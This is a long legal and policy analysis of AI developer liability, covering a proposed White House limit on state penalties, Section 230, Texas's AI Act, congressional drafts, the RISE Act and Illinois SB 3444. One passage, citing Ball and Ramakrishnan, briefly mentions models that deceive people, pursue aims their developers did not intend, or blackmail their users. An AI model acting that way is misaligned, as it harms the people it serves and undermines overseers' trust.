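In Florida's case against OpenAI, the claim that the company misrepresented ChatGPT rests on the kind of consumer protection law that the White House would preserve. But to the extent that Florida seeks penalties on the grounds that ChatGPT helped mass shooters, OpenAI would say that the state is punishing it for other people's crimes.

How much the limit matters depends on which of the two readings applies. If it does not cover negligence, it adds little to the protection developers already have, because secondary liability is already hard to prove. If it does, it would be an immunity in the strict sense. The wording makes no exception for a developer that knew what a user was planning, and it requires nothing of the developer in return.

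### How the limit compares with Section 230

Section 230 protects a service from liability for information that somebody else supplied. The White House's limit would protect a developer even if its own model wrote every word, as long as it was somebody else who broke the law.

| | Section 230 | White House limit on the states |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Federal law since 1996 | Recommendation to Congress |
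| Whom it protects | Providers and users of online services | AI developers |
| When it applies | Another person supplied the information | Another person broke the law with the developer's model |
| What it stops | Most civil claims under state or federal law that treat the service as publisher | State penalties, perhaps including damages for negligence |
| If the company knew | Still protected | No exception in the text |

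The two tests could give opposite results for Dr Reed, the dentist. If the former patient dictates a false accusation and the chatbot adds damaging details, those details weaken a Section 230 defence. They would matter much less under the White House's limit, provided a court treats the patient's libel as "unlawful conduct". But if someone asks a neutral question and the chatbot invents the claim that Dr Reed was suspended, no third party has broken the law and the limit does not apply. The limit would not obviously affect the Raine family's suit either, because they are suing over ChatGPT's replies to their son, not somebody else's crime.

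The limit mentions only developers, so it would not protect a model host such as Hugging Face or a business that builds a chatbot on another company's model. OpenAI would want the protection to cover its work as a deployer too, because it faces some of the strongest claims in that role, such as those over keeping a dangerous user's account open. Congress would have to decide whether a company can use its protection as a developer against such a claim.

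Federal claims would survive in principle, since the limit binds only the states, but that is small comfort to a victim suing for negligence.

### Users the law cannot reach and harms it cannot repair

The case for a shield assumes that action against users can replace pressure on developers. That assumption is most plausible when the user is a bank, hospital or employer, because regulators can identify it and inspect its systems before harm occurs, and it can usually pay for the harm it causes.

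It is much less plausible when the user is an anonymous fraudster abroad. Better-trained investigators could trace the payments and ask the deployer for any account records, but even a well-documented case fails if the authorities where the fraudster lives won't arrest them.

A supporter of the shield can answer that foreign fraudsters also use telephones, and telephone manufacturers don't normally have to repay the victims. That is a good answer if the model merely saved the fraudster time, but it is less convincing if the model gave him an ability he could not otherwise have had, such as imitating a relative's voice.

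Some harms would be too large for any user to repair. SB 1047 was aimed at "critical harms", defined as certain outcomes that caused mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. A person who used a model to help build a biological weapon could go to prison for life but could never compensate the victims, and someone prepared to die in the attack may not care about prison. The law therefore has to prevent such an attack. It can do some of this without regulating developers, for example by requiring companies that make synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. But safeguards in the model could stop the attacker earlier, and a liability shield would remove one reason for developers to build them.

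In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) point to dangers that don't require a malicious user, such as models that deceive people or pursue aims their developers did not intend. These tendencies may arise during training, and users will generally be unable to detect or correct them. The user may even be the victim. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that if an AI system blackmails the person using it, a rule about how that person uses it plainly makes little sense.

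### When rules on use become a burden

Supporters often say that regulating use leaves more room for innovation. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that it can burden the economy more than regulating models does, because far more people use AI than develop it. Their example is HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators seriously considered until March 2025. (Texas later enacted a different law.)

HB 1709 covered developers and distributors as well as businesses that used AI, except small ones. They would have had to write risk management plans and "algorithmic impact assessments" for systems whose decisions could have a "material impact" on a consumer's access to services such as banking and healthcare, or to opportunities such as employment. These requirements might be reasonable for a bank that lets software reject loan applications, but the bill defined "decision" so broadly that it included small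 choices made on the way to a larger one.

Suppose a mid-sized company advertises a vacancy on social media, and the site's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement, which affects who can apply. On Ball and Ramakrishnan's reading, the company might have had to write an impact assessment for posting the advertisement, and possibly another if a language model had helped to draft the job description. A sensible judge might have rejected such claims, but the company would have had to rely on the judge to do so.

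Businesses would also have had to answer technical questions about other companies' models that even expert researchers might struggle with, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan. Some would have given up on AI, and others would have left every decision about it to senior managers. The paper draws on the work of the researcher Jeffrey Ding, who argues that the economic gains from a general-purpose technology often come from its spread through the economy rather than from its invention. A law that discourages ordinary employees from experimenting could therefore do a lot of damage even if it didn't regulate developers.

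This criticism applies more strongly to Howard's proposal than to Perault's. Howard wants duties on deployers, and a legislature could write them as broadly as Texas nearly did, though rules for particular sectors could be much narrower. Perault mostly wants prosecutors to enforce existing laws. That avoids the paperwork, but his proposal offers few new protections to make up for the loss of a claim against the developer.

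### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan do not want to regulate individual frontier models either. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, after a later amendment, at a cost of at least $100 million. Shortly before the veto, OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. A model can also improve with more computing power to think about an answer, which a threshold based on training does not measure.

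Regulating models with dangerous abilities, whatever their size, would be more direct. But Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this would give developers a reason not to look for such abilities, since finding one would subject them to regulation.

They would regulate the largest developers as companies. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to do so in the current one. They compare this with financial regulation. It makes sense to approve each drug because a drug does not usually become riskier after it leaves the factory, but regulators supervise the bank itself because its products can become dangerous overnight if its internal controls fail. An AI developer can likewise create a risk without releasing any model, for instance by letting a foreign government steal a valuable training method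 or failing to notice that an employee is sabotaging its safety systems.

This answers much of Perault's objection about start-ups, because very few of them spend $1 billion a year on research. It has a gap of its own, though, since a company below the threshold might still publish a dangerous model. The paper also leaves open what duties the companies would have, and it is not a proposal about who should pay a victim. Congress could regulate large developers in this way and either shield them from lawsuits or not. (Ball has separately proposed protecting developers that obtain private certification.)

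### What Congress drafted

Congress had already rejected a stronger version of what the White House was asking for. Trahan recounts that in 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws in a large budget bill, and the Senate removed it 99 to 1. The White House then tried to put the ban into a defence bill. When that failed, it ordered the Justice Department to act against states with AI laws.

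Two days before the March framework appeared, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, published a draft bill, the Trump America AI Act, that would instead expose developers to liability. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), the draft would allow negligence, strict liability and warranty claims against developers whose systems cause harm. A deployer that substantially modified a product, or intentionally misused it, would be liable as a developer. Contracts could not waive the right to bring these claims.

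The draft includes financial harm, which could help the scam victim from the opening example with one of her main problems under ordinary negligence law, though she would still have to connect the developer's conduct to her loss. The draft would also repeal Section 230 after two years, and its general savings clause would preserve any "generally applicable law, such as a body of common law". Negligence is part of the common law, which judges develop through their decisions, so Blackburn's wording would protect a state negligence suit much more clearly than the White House's.

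In June, Trahan, California Republican Jay Obernolte and four other House members released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on their use or deployment, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. The preempted laws would include a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. According to a document from Trahan's office, the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois and let state attorneys general enforce the federal standards.

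In exchange, developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, which the draft defines as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage. Licensed outside auditors would check compliance twice a year. Developers would have 15 days to report a serious safety incident and 24 hours to report an imminent risk, and violations could cost them up to $1 million a day. Like Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, the draft selects companies by size. It also regulates some end uses, including through specific penalties for certain financial crimes committed with AI.

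Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that the draft would turn the current floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling. NetChoice, a technology industry group, generally supported the effort but worried about the audits. Neither complaint concerned a shield from lawsuits, and the draft as Roll Call describes it does not contain one. A negligence suit would probably survive, because negligence law does not specifically regulate AI development. The fines would punish a developer but would not compensate anyone it had harmed.

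By September, senators were discussing a different combination. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reports that their bill would give developers of the most advanced models a "duty of care" to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Senate Republican leader John Thune was negotiating with Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

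The senators were discussing enforcement by the government, whereas victims enforce the duty of care in negligence law by suing. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a republished Reuters story, says that the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps and send auditors to test its products. The story's sources did not make clear what would count as reasonable.

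The bill would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. An aide gave the example of someone using AI to design nuclear or biological weapons. If that preemption extended to damages claims, people injured in such an attack could lose the right to sue the developer for negligence under state law. The bill would then impose a federal duty on developers but partly shield them from liability in exactly the cases where the attacker could never pay damages. Stan (2026) notes in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that negotiators had published no text and were still arguing over who would run the safety tests.

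| Text | Shield for developers | Duty on developers | State negligence suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackburn draft, March | None | Duty to prevent foreseeable harm, with liability to victims | Survives under the savings clause |
| White House framework, March | Yes, against state penalties for other people's unlawful conduct | Only for services that minors are likely to use | Unclear |
| President Trump's executive order on frontier models, shortly before the June draft | None | None, because the federal reviews are voluntary | Unaffected |
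| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June | None, though it preempts state laws on development | Safety plans, audits and incident reports | Probably survives |
| Senate talks, September | Possible for catastrophic risks | Duty to design against catastrophic risks | Depends on the final wording |

### From the September talks to the November elections

The Senate talks ran out of time before the elections. Members of Congress also disagreed about whether to act at all. According to NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026), House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, said AI companies could slow down on their own if they wanted to, while the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, called for immediate action. President Trump said on 14 September that existing powers were enough to regulate and prosecute technology companies.

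Relying on existing law can increase liability as well as reduce it. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that by mid-October the Trump administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. This was a marked change of emphasis from March, when the White House was warning Congress about excessive litigation.

Josh Hawley, the Republican who had tried to exclude AI from Section 230, and the Democrat Chris Murphy also proposed a bill that would impose civil and criminal liability on developers and operators of AI agents involved in hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). On 7 October Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

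In November the Democrats won control of both houses of Congress. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) counts 256 House seats for the Democrats and 169 for the Republicans, and 55 Senate seats to 44, with a few results still to come. The Democrats plan bills on independent testing and on when AI companies are liable for harm, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026).

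Trahan is also strengthening the FRONTIER Act, which she and Obernolte introduced over the summer. Her new version would give independent evaluators a permanent place inside the largest AI companies and require developers to report near misses. The government could order a company to correct a problem, or pause a model if the company failed to control a catastrophic risk. In her account of the changes, Trahan does not offer developers a liability shield in return for these duties.

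President Trump can still veto any of this. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. By WilmerHale's figures, the Democrats would need 34 Republicans in the House and 12 in the Senate. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees the veto as an opening for light-touch rules that both sides could accept.

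Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects a tougher result. He predicts that early in 2027 Congress will pass a bill with mandatory testing and narrower preemption than the FRONTIER Act, and he thinks even strict liability for developers may be up for discussion. He also thinks Trump might sign a strong bill after such a heavy defeat, though he admits that nothing about Trump is certain. If Trump refuses, Democrats could attach AI rules to one of the routine bills that Congress has to pass every year, as the White House tried to do with its ban on state laws.

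## Texas: an enacted law that punishes intent and excuses developers for others' use

Texas already has a law that does part of what the White House asked Congress to do. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (HB 149), which took effect on 1 January 2026, penalises companies that build or deploy AI for certain bad purposes but excuses them when other people misuse their systems. It also overrides any city or county rule on the use of AI.

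Tech Policy Press' *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation* calls the Act a "middle path" that focuses on how AI is used rather than how powerful models are. But most of the Act's prohibitions apply to those who develop, deploy or distribute a system. Someone who types a criminal request into a chatbot probably violates none of them, and Texas relies on its ordinary criminal law for such users.

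### What the state must prove

The Texas Legislature's *Chapter 552. Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) contains the main prohibitions. All of them depend on the defendant's intent, but the required intent varies.

| Section | Who must comply | What it forbids | Intent required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 552.052 | Anyone | Developing or deploying AI to encourage self-harm, violence or crime | An intentional aim to incite or encourage it |
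| 552.053 | Government bodies | Scoring people on their behaviour or traits in ways that lead to unfair treatment | Intent to assign a social score |
| 552.054 | Government bodies | Identifying people from biometric data or online images without consent, if this infringes their rights | The purpose of identifying a specific person |
| 552.055 | Anyone | Developing or deploying AI to infringe constitutional rights | Sole intent |
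| 552.056 | Anyone, with exceptions for insurers and banks | Developing or deploying AI to discriminate unlawfully | Intent, which unequal results alone don't prove |
| 552.057(1) | Anyone | Developing or distributing AI to make child abuse images or illegal sexual deepfakes | Sole intent |
| 552.057(2) | Anyone | Developing or distributing AI that imitates a child in sexual text conversations | The person must act "intentionally" |

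A company can do a lot of harm without breaking these rules. Suppose it trains a companion chatbot to keep people talking, and the chatbot tells a suicidal teenager that he would be better off dead. Section 552.052 probably doesn't apply, because the company may have been careless or reckless but did not aim to make anyone kill himself.

Sole intent is the hardest test to meet. Read literally, it would not cover a developer who wanted to sell an image model both to advertising agencies and to people who make sexual deepfakes, because that developer had two aims. According to the Texas House's *Bill Analysis C.S.H.B. 149*, an earlier version required courts to consider marketing materials or terms of use when judging sole intent. The enacted text omits this requirement, but judges can still treat an advertisement as evidence. The omission may help the state, since a company can easily write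 terms that forbid deepfakes and then not enforce them.

The rule on chatbots that imitate children is less clear, because a court would have to decide what "intentionally" covers. If the developer must have meant the chatbot to imitate a child, the rule applies only to products designed to do so. If the developer need only have meant to release the chatbot, the rule could apply to a general-purpose one that users prompt to imitate a child.

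### When somebody else misuses the system

Under Section 552.105(e)(1), a court may not find a defendant liable if "another person uses" its AI system "in a manner prohibited by this chapter". This defence is open to deployers as well as developers, whereas the White House's wording mentions only developers. It has no exception for companies that knew about the misuse, and it doesn't require them to have tried to stop it.

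The defence usually adds little, because a company whose customers misuse its product rarely has the required intent anyway. It could matter more under the rule on imitating children. If that rule covers general-purpose chatbots, a developer could escape liability by showing that a user had prompted its chatbot to imitate a child.

The law is poorly drafted. Most of the chapter's prohibitions cover developing, deploying or distributing AI, so it is unclear what a private user would have to do to use a system in a prohibited "manner". The defence could also excuse too much. Someone who built and sold a program solely for making child abuse images might argue that it protects him because only his customers made any. A court would probably reject this argument, because Section 552.057 expressly covers "assisting or aiding in producing" such images, and those words would mean little if a customer's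 crime excused the seller.

### Testing, notice and fines

A company also has a defence if it discovers a violation through outside feedback, by following state agency guidelines, or through testing, including red-team testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Discovery through an internal review counts if the company substantially complies with a recognised risk framework, such as the generative AI profile from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Gollwitzer (2025), in *Texas 89th Legislature*, summarises compliance with the framework as a defence in its own right, but under the statute the company must also discover the violation through the review.

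Ball and Ramakrishnan worried that regulating dangerous abilities would discourage developers from looking for them. Texas's defence rewards companies for looking but doesn't require them to fix what they find. A company might also gain the defence by learning of a violation through a complaint, whereas a website that learns of an infringement risks losing its safe harbour under copyright's notice-and-takedown rules.

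The Act also presumes that a defendant used reasonable care unless the state proves otherwise. This looks like a remnant of an earlier draft, which required reasonable care and gave the presumption only to companies that had carried out their duties. The presumption has little effect in the enacted chapter because the chapter imposes no general duty of care.

Only the attorney general can sue under the Act, but victims can complain through an online form. Skadden's *Texas Charts New Path on AI With Landmark Regulation* (2025) explains that the attorney general cannot investigate under the Act without such a complaint, though he can act on violations he finds while investigating under other state laws.

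Before suing, he must send the company written notice and wait 60 days. He cannot sue if, within that time, the company cures the violation, documents how it did so and changes its policies to prevent another. Otherwise a court can order it to stop and impose penalties of:

- $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation the court considers curable;
- $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation it considers incurable; and
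- $2,000 to $40,000 for each day a violation continues.

A company that continued a violation for a hundred days could therefore owe up to $4 million in daily penalties. The attorney general cannot seek penalties over a system that nobody has deployed.

### What the shield leaves open

The defences apply to a defendant "in an action under this section", so they work only against the attorney general's claims under the Act. They do not stop anyone from suing for negligence or product liability.

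A company might claim broader protection under another sentence, which provides that the chapter is no basis for a private lawsuit over a violation of the chapter "or any other law". The natural reading is that the Act creates no new right to sue but leaves existing rights in place. The sentence probably does stop a victim from arguing that a company was negligent simply because it broke the Act.

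Besides its consumer protection claim, Florida has pleaded negligence, gross negligence and strict liability in its suit against OpenAI, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The Texas Act would not bar claims of these kinds in Texas, though plaintiffs would still have to prove duty and causation or a defect.

Texas can pursue AI companies most easily under consumer protection law, because that law concerns what a company told the public. Driscoll (2026), in *Texas AI Law at 6 Months*, notes that the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act requires less proof than the AI Act's intent tests. The attorney general's office used the Deceptive Trade Practices Act in 2024 to reach a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a healthcare AI company. The settlement required the company to disclose how it measured its product's accuracy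 and to stop misrepresenting what the product could do.

### An image generator and a company that knows

Suppose a Texas company runs an image generator on its website. Most customers make advertisements and birthday cards, but one request in ten is to undress a woman in a photograph. The company can see this in its logs, and several women have complained. Managers leave the tool unchanged because the users pay. A former patient then uses it to make a fake nude of Dr Reed, the dentist from the earlier examples, and posts it online.

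The company is probably not liable under the AI Act. It built the generator partly for advertisements and birthday cards, so the attorney general cannot show that its sole intent was to make illegal deepfakes. Its knowledge and profits do not change that. Even if he could show sole intent, the company would argue that another person had misused its system.

The attorney general would have a better case if the company had advertised the tool as a way to undress "anyone you know". Making such pictures without consent can be a crime in Texas, and Section 552.052 forbids deploying AI with an intentional aim to encourage crime, even if that is not the only aim. The company would again blame its users, but the state could answer that the company itself encouraged the crime, regardless of what users did next.

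A second company might retrain the same model into an app that only undresses people in pictures. This company is the most likely to be liable under Section 552.057, but it could claim that it intended the app for pictures of consenting adults. If the attorney general objected, the company would have 60 days to cure the violation. A repository that hosted the company's model would also be "distributing" it, but it would be very difficult to prove that the repository's sole intent was to help make illegal pictures.

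The former patient did not develop, deploy or distribute an AI system, so the AI Act probably doesn't apply to him. He may have committed a crime under SB 441, a Texas law of the same year on sexual deepfakes. Dr Reed can also sue him under that law if he meant to harm her and the picture reveals her identity.

That law may also help Dr Reed against the first company. Gollwitzer explains that the owner of a website or app who recklessly facilitates or profits from such a picture is liable for damages if he doesn't remove it within 72 hours of a request. If the picture is still in the company's online gallery, Dr Reed can ask the company to delete it and sue if it doesn't. The company might invoke Section 230, but *Bouck* suggests that this defence is weaker when the company's own tool made the picture.

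Another state law, HB 581, covers websites with public tools for making artificial sexual material harmful to minors. These sites must check users' ages and ensure that the person in the source photograph is an adult who consented. Penalties can reach $10,000 a day, though a company can qualify for a safe harbour by taking steps to limit such material. If the generator falls within HB 581, that law poses a greater legal risk to its owner than the AI Act does.

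An ordinary negligence claim would be difficult for Dr Reed, because her main injuries are distress and humiliation. In *Boyles v. Kerr* (1993), a case about a secretly recorded sex tape, the Texas Supreme Court held that people have no general duty to avoid carelessly causing emotional distress.

### What the 2024 draft would have done

Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican state representative, published a draft AI bill in October 2024 and filed a version of it that December as HB 1709, which Ball and Ramakrishnan criticised for its paperwork. Driscoll attributes the bill's failure to industry opposition and the Trump administration's policy of encouraging innovation. Capriglione filed HB 149 in March 2025, and Governor Greg Abbott signed it on 22 June. Davis Polk's *Texas governor signs Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025) calls the new law a significant departure from the original.

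The table compares the first draft, Capriglione's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, with the law.

| | October 2024 draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Reasonable care to prevent discrimination by "high-risk" systems, with impact assessments twice a year | None |
| Sexual deepfakes | No system "capable of producing" illegal ones | No system made or distributed with that sole intent |
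| Misuse by another person | No defence | A complete defence under the Act |
| Suits by consumers | Yes, for court orders and legal fees but not damages | No |
| Time to cure a violation | 30 days | 60 days |
| Highest penalty per violation | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Small businesses | Exempt | Covered |
| Open-source developers | Exempt on conditions | No special exemption |

The draft would have made the first company in the example liable as soon as its generator could produce an illegal deepfake. Capable image models can usually do this, at least after retraining, so the draft would also have outlawed many tools that people mostly use lawfully. A test based on knowledge or recklessness would have fallen between the draft and the enacted law, which requires intent. Texas legislators adopted such a test for website owners' liability in SB 441, passed in the same session.

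The House committee added the defence for other people's misuse when it rewrote HB 149. In the same rewrite, it removed a ban on AI systems that intentionally use deceptive trade practices and a consumer's right to appeal against certain decisions made by AI.

### Enforcement and imitation

By early June 2026 nobody had sued or imposed a penalty under the Act, according to Driscoll. The state's new AI council had issued no guidance either.

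Attorney General Ken Paxton then brought his largest AI case under the state's consumer laws against deceptive trade practices, suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 23 October. Smalley (2026), in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*, reports that Texas is seeking up to $10,000 per violation and a court order that would keep minors off ChatGPT and require a court-appointed expert to approve new models. OpenAI responded that it works with experts to reduce risks and that safety standards should apply to the whole industry.

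Paxton alleges that ChatGPT has aided mass shooters and encouraged people to kill themselves. To win under the AI Act, he would have to prove that OpenAI intended to encourage violence or suicide, and OpenAI could answer that the shooters had misused its product. Under consumer law, he can argue instead that OpenAI misled people about how safe ChatGPT was.

Only the attorney general, Ken Paxton, can enforce the AI Act, so victims also have no recourse under it if he declines to act. Klibanoff (2026) notes in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* that Elon Musk, whose company competes with OpenAI, was helping to fund Paxton's Senate campaign, and that Texas had taken no action against Musk over sexual deepfakes made with his chatbot, Grok. She does not show that the money influenced Paxton.

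Those priorities may now change. In November, Nathan Johnson became the first Democrat to win the attorney general's office in almost 30 years (Klibanoff, 2026, *Nathan Johnson wins Texas attorney general's office in big upset*). He wants to focus on consumer protection (Asch, 2026, *Texas' new attorney general wants to focus on consumer protection*). Democrats will control the Texas House from January while Republicans keep the Senate (Cobler, 2026, *Bill filing begins for a divided 2027 Texas Legislature*), so any change to the Act will need support from both parties. HB 914, which has already been filed, would require businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with AI (600 ESPN El Paso, *Texas Wants Businesses to Tell You When You're Talking to AI*).

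In June, Driscoll considered it an open question whether other states would follow Texas. He thought its approach might appeal to them if the Justice Department defeated Colorado's more demanding AI law and left the Texas law alone. But a state that copied only the defence for other people's misuse could give developers a much stronger shield than Texas does. The Texas defence accompanies prohibitions that already require bad intent. If a law instead required developers to take reasonable care against foreseeable misuse, the same defence could excuse them from that duty whenever the misuse occurred.

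## Immunity in exchange for disclosure or certification: the RISE Act and Illinois SB 3444

A Texas company can use the defence for other people's misuse even if it did nothing to prevent it. Three American proposals would instead protect developers only in exchange for disclosure or certification. The RISE Act, a bill in Congress, would shield developers that publish detailed information about AI products for doctors, lawyers and other professionals. Illinois SB 3444 would shield developers of the largest models from liability for disasters if they published safety plans. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, proposes shielding developers that pass inspection by a licensed private certifier.

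The RISE Act calls its protection immunity, but a developer can lose it by breaking the conditions, so it is in substance a safe harbour like the other two.

### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* as S. 2081 in June 2025. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. New York's RAISE Act is a different measure.

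The shield applies when a "learned professional" uses an AI product to serve a client and the product makes an error. A learned professional has specialised training and a licence, owes clients a duty of care and exercises independent judgement. The bill does not apply when someone asks a chatbot about her own chest pain, even if her doctor uses the same model.

"Developer" here includes a company that sells an AI product under its own brand, regardless of who trained the underlying model. If a medical software firm built a diagnostic tool on an OpenAI model, both companies could claim the shield.

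To qualify, a developer must publish two documents before it deploys the product. One is a model card, which describes the sources of the training data and the product's testing, performance, intended uses and limitations. The card must be at least as rigorous as those of the developer's industry peers.

The other is a model specification, which sets out the instructions that shape the product's behaviour. These include the system prompt (text the model receives before the user's first message), any guiding document used in training, and the guidance for people who rate the model's answers. A lawyer who read the system prompt might learn, for instance, that the seller had told the model never to express doubt. Developers can redact only those trade secrets that are unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing.

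The developer must also give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations, the ways it fails and the tasks it suits. It must update its disclosures within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a material new way the product fails. A developer that misses this deadline loses the shield only if the missing update causes harm after the deadline.

Developers get no immunity for recklessness or wilful misconduct. Otherwise, the immunity overrides state law, though victims could still bring state-law claims for fraud or knowing misrepresentation.

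How much carelessness the RISE Act would excuse depends on its definition of "error". One kind of error is an output that is false, misleading or incomplete "in a manner that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm". In an ordinary negligence case, a plaintiff tries to prove that kind of foreseeability. Under the RISE Act, proving it would bring the error within the liability shield. The plaintiff would then have to show that the developer was reckless, which generally means it knew of a serious risk and disregarded it.

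The other kind of error is a product's failure to do something it is explicitly or implicitly presented as able to do. This category would probably cover many unforeseeable mistakes for which a developer might otherwise face strict liability.

### A missed blood clot

Suppose a 34-year-old woman sees her doctor about chest pain and breathlessness. He types her symptoms into an AI diagnostic assistant, which suggests a strained muscle and ranks a blood clot in the lung as very unlikely. He sends her home, and the clot does permanent damage.

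Under existing law, the patient can sue the doctor for malpractice. She can also try to sue the developer for negligence or, if the court treats the software as a product, for a defect. Because her injury is physical, the rule on purely financial loss that would obstruct the scam victim's claim doesn't apply to her. The RISE Act would not change her case against the doctor, but her case against the developer would depend on what the developer knew and when.

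| What the developer did | Her claim against the developer |
|---|---|
| Found in testing that the product misses clots in younger women, and documented the problem | Fails |
| Never tested the product on younger women, though a careful developer would have | Fails |
| Discovered the problem on 1 March and published nothing; she saw the doctor on 20 March | Probably fails, unless the silence was reckless |
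| Discovered the problem on 1 March and published nothing; she saw the doctor on 20 April | Can proceed if an update would have prevented the injury |
| Knew of dozens of missed clots and still advertised the product for chest pain | Can probably proceed, as recklessness or knowing misrepresentation |

The patient is worst off if the developer never ran the test. The doctor may have a good defence, since the documentation gave him no warning and other competent doctors may have relied on the product too. She could then lose against both the doctor and the developer, even though a careful developer would have prevented her injury.

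The bill might also discourage testing, because a developer must document only the limitations it knows about. The rule on matching industry peers may not prevent this, since it arguably concerns how rigorously a developer describes its tests, not how many it runs.

The April patient's claim is stronger but still difficult, because she has to show that the doctor would have read the update and acted on it. Many doctors don't reread a model card every month, so the developer could argue that its failure to update the card made no difference.

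### The case for making the professional responsible

Lummis argues that professionals who use AI should remain responsible for their advice. In a press release, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), her office says these professionals still have a duty to verify what the system produces. It adds that current rules expose developers to legal risk even when trained, licensed people use their tools responsibly, and that differences between states discourage investment.

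Jack Solowey of the Cato Institute makes the economic argument in The Regulatory Review's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users' Securities Violations*. Economists often recommend placing liability on the "least cost avoider", whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply. Solowey expects a stockbroking firm that uses a general-purpose model to be better placed than the model's developer to avoid breaking securities law, because the firm knows how it is using the model and may have a compliance team. Even an amateur investor can usually buy advice about one planned transaction for less than it would cost a developer to guard against every possible violation.

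He also expects plaintiffs and regulators to pursue AI companies because they look able to pay, even when a user is directly responsible. The companies would then regularly pay for other people's violations.

The argument works well when a professional can check the output. A lawyer can look up every case a chatbot cites, while a developer cannot easily know which citations will end up in a court filing. A doctor also has advantages over the developer, since he can examine the patient, ask about her history and order a scan.

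But the doctor is badly placed to discover that the product misses clots in younger women. He may see only a few lung clots a year, whereas the developer could test the product on thousands of past cases. The easiest way to prevent this injury was probably for the developer to find the pattern and for the doctor to act on the warning. The RISE Act encourages the developer to disclose its findings but does little to make it look for such patterns.

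Solowey was also arguing against a different bill, the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act, which would have made AI providers liable for users' securities violations unless the providers had taken reasonable preventive steps. He objected partly because it would treat providers as having a guilty state of mind that existing law requires plaintiffs to prove. That objection supports keeping ordinary fault rules, and the RISE Act would depart from them in the opposite direction by excusing developers that were at fault.

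Still, the RISE Act has one clear advantage over the broader shields: it leaves the victim with a defendant who, unlike the fraudster in the scam example, is identifiable, licensed and usually insured.

### What Illinois SB 3444 would cover

Bill Cunningham, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 3444 on 4 February 2026, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). The bill deals with catastrophes, unlike the RISE Act.

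The bill, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would shield developers from liability for "critical harms". These are harms that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people, or do at least $1 billion in property damage. A frontier model must have caused or materially enabled the harm in one of two ways:

- through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or
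- through conduct "with no meaningful human intervention" that would be a crime if a person did it.

SB 3444 defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train or cost more than $100 million in computing. California's vetoed SB 1047 used similar figures but was amended to require that a model meet both tests. SB 3444 would therefore cover more models, though still not small ones. A start-up whose cheaper model contributed to the same disaster would face ordinary liability, even though supporters of shields often say that start-ups are least able to afford lawsuits.

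The developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It must also have published a safety and security protocol, followed it before releasing the model, and, at release, published a report on its risk assessments and what it did about any risks.

The protocol has to summarise how the developer tests for dangers, what results would worry it, how it reduces risks and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. The bill sets no minimum standard for any of this. A developer must disclose whether it uses outside evaluators, but it doesn't have to use them. It has to follow its protocol only until release. If it promised to monitor the model for dangerous use and stopped a month after release, that lapse alone would not break the condition as written.

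Developers could skip both documents for a new model if they did not reasonably foresee that its abilities or risks would differ materially from those of a model they had already evaluated in a similar way.

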